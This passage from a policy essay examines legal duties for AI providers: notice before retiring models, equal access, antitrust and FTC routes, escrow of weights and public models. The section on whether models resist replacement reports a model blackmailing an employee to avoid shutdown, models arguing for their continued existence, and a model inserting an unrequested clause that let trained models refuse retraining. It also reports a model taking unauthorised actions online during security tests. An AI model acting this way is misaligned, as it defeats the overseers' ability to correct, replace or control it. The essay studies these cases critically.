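Safety researchers have their own reason to want older models, which may give the most reliable results on a test once it is public. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have been in that training data. A newer model might recognise the scenario and behave well for that reason.

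Old models also make it possible to check whether a correction worked. The weakness in Sonnet 4.5's narrow training became clearer when Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with later models. Anthropic can make such comparisons at any time, but outside researchers can repeat an experiment only while they have access to the model.

Gradual replacement can limit the damage from a bad correction. An undiscovered fault in the new model affects fewer customers if half are still using the old snapshot than if all of them moved on the same day. Comparing the two groups' complaints may also reveal the fault sooner.

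Advance disclosure helps for a similar reason, because it gives outsiders time to test a new version before most customers depend on it. Their tests can reveal serious misbehaviour. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual safeguards, so ordinary customers did not face quite the same risk.

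These are good arguments for continued research access, but they don't justify making a provider keep a flawed model on general sale. Researchers studying flattery need the flattering model, but that is no reason to give it to people asking ChatGPT for advice. Someone outside the company should have a say in which researchers get access, since a provider might otherwise turn away its critics.

### Do models resist replacement?

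According to Anthropic's summary of the Claude 4 system card, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence in fictional scenarios where the company planned to take it offline and replace it, especially when the replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes used unethical ones when the scenario left it no ethical option.

In one blackmail scenario, the model reads in company emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that decides to use the affair against him, reasoning that its main goal is to serve American interests and that it can't do so after a shutdown. In this example, the model resists because shutdown would interfere with the goal it was given, a reason that doesn't depend on fearing death.

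Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who said that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", including policymakers. A scenario designed to be vivid is a poor guide to how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. The exercise still shows that training had left a serious gap, which matters more as companies give models access to their email and other systems.

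Newer models do much better on these tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% for this kind of misbehaviour, and Anthropic has used the new training methods on every Claude model released since. After training on ethical advice, one experimental model considered five responses to the planned wipe, including blackmail. It chose to comply because the company's leaders had made a legitimate decision. Kutasov and colleagues caution that good scores on their tests do not guarantee safety in every situation.

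*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) gives a less encouraging example. Lundqvist used Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents for training a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. The method worked for other unusual beliefs, but the trained model never agreed to retraining it found objectionable. Opus 5.5 had added an unrequested clause that allowed a model to refuse to make changes itself if it found them abhorrent, so the experiment can't show whether the method would have worked without the clause. Lundqvist calls the evidence highly anecdotal, but the clause is worrying because developers increasingly use AI models to prepare the training of other models.

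Anthropic wants to make models less likely to resist being replaced, both by training them to respond better to replacement and by making retirement less threatening, for instance by preserving their weights and recording their preferences. A model that expects its developer to preserve it may have less reason to resist. These steps are inexpensive and probably worth taking, but Anthropic's announcement includes no measurement of how much they help.

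There are reasons to doubt that gentler retirement helps much. In the blackmail scenario, the model acted to keep working towards its goal, which it can't do from storage. Opus 4 also resisted most when its successor would have different values. A developer correcting a flaw may be changing the model's values on purpose, so gentler retirement may help least in the cases where correction matters most.

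Interviews with models are also hard to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on Claude's constitution gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so a calm answer about retirement may show only that the model has learned how Claude is supposed to feel.

On present evidence, training is a better remedy than gentler retirement, because researchers have measured large improvements from it. The training needs to be broad, since a narrow fix could teach a model to pass the blackmail test without making it more willing to accept correction in other situations. Researchers could test gentler retirement by running the same scenario many times and telling the model in half the runs that its weights will be preserved.

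A continuity duty could make a model's resistance to retirement slightly more dangerous by lengthening the time between the announcement and the retirement. A model with web access could read about its own retirement and still have six months of work ahead of it, some of it inside companies' systems. If its training has worked, this should make no difference to how it behaves. As a precaution, the provider could cut off the model's access to the systems used to train and deploy its successor without shortening the customers' notice.

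## Ways to impose the duties, and alternatives to them

A federal statute imposes common-carrier duties on telephone companies, and an agency enforces it. Congress could pass a similar statute for AI, but regulators, courts, states and customers can each impose some of the duties without a new federal statute.

| Route | Who could enforce it | Duties it could carry | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
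| Act of Congress | An agency, state attorneys general or customers, as Congress decides | All five | The First Amendment, if the act covers what an assistant says |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule | The FTC | Equal treatment, and perhaps notice to consumers | Courts disagree about its power to write competition rules |
| Antitrust remedy | The FTC, the Justice Department, states or injured companies | Access and equal treatment | Someone must first prove an antitrust violation |
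| State law | The state's attorney general, and customers if the law allows it | All five, within the state | Congress can override it |
| EU Digital Markets Act | The European Commission, and customers in national courts | Equal treatment and data export | Its list of services does not include AI models |
| Purchasing contract | The buyer | Whatever the buyer can negotiate | It protects only the buyer |
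| Voluntary pledge | The FTC or a state, if the company breaks a public promise | Mostly notice | The company can withdraw it |

### The American routes

Ramzanali and Rajan call an act of Congress the most direct way to impose the duties, and suggest the FTC, the FCC or a new digital regulator to enforce them. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new expert agency, because existing agencies rely on laws written for other industries.

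The FTC could try to impose the duties on its own, using its power over "unfair methods of competition". It used that power in 2024 to ban most non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival. A federal court in Texas blocked the ban nationwide, holding that the agency "lacks substantive rulemaking authority" over such methods, as Foley's *Five Takeaways From the FTC's Decision to Abandon the Noncompete Rule* reports. The D.C. Circuit had taken the opposite view in 1973. A Pennsylvania judge had also done so a few weeks before the Texas ruling, according to JD Supra's *FTC Abandons Noncompete Rule, Announces Targeted Enforcement Actions Amidst FTC Staffing Shake-ups*.

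No appeals court settled the disagreement, because the FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the ban because he thought the agency had no authority to issue it. The FTC would write a neutrality rule for AI only under commissioners who disagreed with him, and they would have to defend it in court for years. Congress could remove the doubt about the agency's authority by defining discrimination between API customers as unfair competition, as Ramzanali and Rajan suggest.

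The FTC has clearer authority to write rules against deceiving consumers, which might support a notice rule for apps like ChatGPT. But the agency must follow a demanding procedure. In July 2025 an appeals court struck down the FTC's rule on cancelling subscriptions because the agency had skipped a required analysis of the costs.

Antitrust suits can lead to duties of access. In September 2025 a judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. But the government had sued in October 2020, and most AI start-ups could not wait five years. Windsurf would probably have lost such a case anyway, since Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs was well below the level at which courts usually find monopoly power.

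States can move faster. California passed its own net neutrality act in 2018, after the FCC had repealed the federal rules. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the act, reasoning that the FCC had given up its own power to impose such rules and so could not stop a state from imposing them. The Sixth Circuit's broadband decision may therefore help states that want to regulate AI, because if assistants are information services, the FCC would struggle to prevent a state from imposing carrier duties on them.

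A provider can respond to a state law by leaving the state. New York required broadband companies to offer low-income households a plan for $15 a month, and the law survived a long court challenge. When it took effect in January 2025, AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service there. Leaving California would cost an AI company much more. But even there, the company might withhold a new model, so a small state should be cautious about acting alone.

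### Europe, contracts and pledges

The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. A gatekeeper must let users export their data, may not use its business customers' private data to compete with them, and may not rank its own products above theirs. The Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Act covers virtual assistants and cloud computing, so ChatGPT or a cloud service that hosts models might qualify. An API for a model fits neither category neatly. The Act does not require gatekeepers to keep old models available.

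Purchasing contracts can impose continuity more precisely. US federal service contracts can already include a clause requiring the supplier to continue for up to 90 days after the contract expires while a successor takes over. A hospital group could ask for the same, along with early access to new versions. But consumers and two-person start-ups have to accept the provider's standard terms.

Voluntary pledges cover those smaller customers. Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that companies will make serious pledges without pressure from lawmakers. OpenAI's longer notice periods are some evidence against their view, since no American law required them, although angry customers did press for more notice.

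Pledges are also more enforceable than they look. If OpenAI retired a main API model on one month's notice, with no safety or compliance reason, the FTC could argue that its promise of six months' notice had deceived customers. That would be a fairly ordinary deception case, because the length of notice is easy to verify.

In a draft policy statement of July 2026, the FTC proposed using this power much more broadly. The draft says that AI developers "likely" commit false advertising when they steer a model's answers towards objectives users don't expect. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the draft does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Noble and Tsukayama add in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Both objections are persuasive,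 but neither would apply to a case about a broken promise to give notice.

An industry body could also enforce companies' pledges. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities law and a government agency supervises it. Without a statute, an AI version would have little to enforce except the companies' promises.

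### What the current federal proposals contain

The main federal proposals of 2026 are about safety. They do not set out duties of access or continuity.

The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill that went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains. Its nearest equivalent to a notice duty is a required report on each new or substantially modified model, covering the model's abilities, restrictions and risks. The developer could publish this report on the day of release, giving customers no time to prepare. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a modification counts as substantial only if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made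 its model flatter users, would almost certainly not have qualified.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, but no such right for customers appears in the summary.

Even so, this procedure might make interruptions more predictable. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. An order under the bill would have to state its reasons and the conditions for ending it. But the department cited national security in June, and the bill might not stop it from using export controls this way again.

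Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking it would cause "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". This is the nearest any of the proposals comes to protecting continuity. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in service. This omission is serious because the court would have to treat customers' reliance on a model as a reason not to block it, but might not consider the danger to other people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said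 it will revise the draft, but the wording it has called imprecise concerns the override of state laws.

Senator Maria Cantwell's plan of 7 October calls for federal safety standards and an independent audit before a company releases a covered model. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles, which also include protecting children, supporting workers and cooperating with other countries. None of the six imposes a duty to serve customers, treat them equally or keep a model available.

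States could still pass some laws of their own under these proposals. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, but probably not a California law on equal treatment of API customers.

### Capture, delay and protection from rivals

The standard objection to utility regulation is that the regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* argues that the risk is highest for an agency that writes rules for one industry, because neither the agency nor the established companies want new developments to disrupt them. Companies that help design the first rules can also choose ones that cost their rivals more.

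From 1938, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. A Senate inquiry found that between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines and granted none. Flights within California, which the board did not control, cost roughly half as much as interstate flights of similar length. Congress ended the board's control over routes and fares in stages from 1978.

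Slow regulatory approval can hold back improvements, as it did with railways. In 1961 the Southern Railway built larger grain wagons and proposed to cut its grain rates by more than half. Barge and trucking companies objected, and the Interstate Commerce Commission did not finally approve the cut until 1965. An AI provider that needed permission for each new model could face a similar delay, and its competitors could be among those objecting.

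Defenders of the tradition reply that deregulation did harm too. Ganesh Sitaraman, who has written a book on airlines, argues that it led to mergers, worse service and the loss of flights to smaller cities. Four airlines now carry most American passengers. Congress expected some of this in 1978 and began paying airlines to keep serving small communities they would otherwise have abandoned. Fares fell after deregulation, but they had also been falling before it, so economists disagree about how much of the decline it caused.

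A better reply is that some utility rules help new companies. In 1971 the FCC restricted how telephone companies could run their own data-processing businesses, to stop them from using the network to favour those businesses. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Tim Wu, who coined the term "net neutrality", calls these restrictions the first net neutrality rules. Independent online services later grew on the same telephone lines. Unlike the airline board, which kept rivals out by controlling entry and fares, the FCC limited what incumbents could do to the companies that depended on them.

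The objection is therefore strong against licensing AI companies or approving their prices, and weaker against a rule on notice or equal treatment. It still has some force against such a rule because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones, which is another reason for a size threshold.

Capture can also happen without a regulator. Anthropic's draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock told Hashim's readers that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would instead license the evaluators and have Congress's watchdog report each year on their independence.

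### Four substitutes

One alternative to the duties is to make it easier to switch providers, which might avoid some of the harms. Since 1996, American law has let telephone customers keep their numbers when they change companies. ChatGPT and Claude users can already export their conversations, and another assistant can read the files. Several providers accept requests in the format OpenAI uses, so a business may be able to connect to a new model in an afternoon. But rewriting the instructions and testing the results takes much longer, and a customer can't move a fine-tuned OpenAI model to another provider.

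A law could still remove the artificial obstacles to switching. The AI Neutrality draft would ban switching fees, and the EU's Data Act will ban them for cloud services from 12 January 2027. A right to export data should also survive the closure of an account, since people whose accounts have been closed need it most. Easier switching reduces the harm from a refusal or a price rise, but not from the loss of a particular model. Someone who valued GPT-4o's manner could move all their old conversations to Gemini, but they would still be talking to a different model.

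Open weights solve that problem for anyone able to run the model on their own computers. Customers who rent the model from a hosting company have less protection, since most of the unannounced changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in hosted open models. Licence terms can also be discriminatory, as Ramzanali and Rajan point out. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

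Open weights don't remedy unequal access to the best closed models. Windsurf's customers wanted Claude, and a free model some months behind it was a poor substitute. Open weights also make correction much harder, because a developer that finds a dangerous fault can publish a new version but can't recall the old one. Cantwell's plan calls for specialised safety standards for open models, which would help most before release.

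A narrower option is to release the weights of only retired models, as xAI did with Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Alternatively, a provider could place the weights in escrow. Software companies already do this with source code by leaving a copy with an independent agent, who gives it to customers if the company fails or stops supporting the product. Escrow would fix the main weakness of Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, which is that the promise lasts only as long as the company does.

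The escrow agent should not automatically publish the weights. It could let an approved host run the model behind filters, or refuse to release it if the provider retired it for a serious fault. GPT-4o would be a difficult case because of its flattery. Someone would also have to pay for the servers and take responsibility for the model's mistakes. Escrow does not address harms that occur before retirement, including refusals, unequal treatment and unannounced changes.

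Finally, a government could run a model itself. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open model trained on a public supercomputer. A public service could guarantee everyone a basic assistant, which would remove much of the reason to impose a duty to serve on private companies. In the United States, the *Memphis Light* ruling on city-owned utilities suggests that a public service might have to offer users an appeal before closing their accounts.

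Keeping a public model close to the frontier would be expensive, and politicians might try to influence its answers. A government that ordered its agencies to stop using Claude during a dispute with Anthropic could also interfere with a service it owned. A public model would not stop private companies from discriminating among customers. If Anthropic refused to sell its best coding model to a rival toolmaker, the toolmaker could use the public one, but its customers might still leave for a competitor that had Claude.
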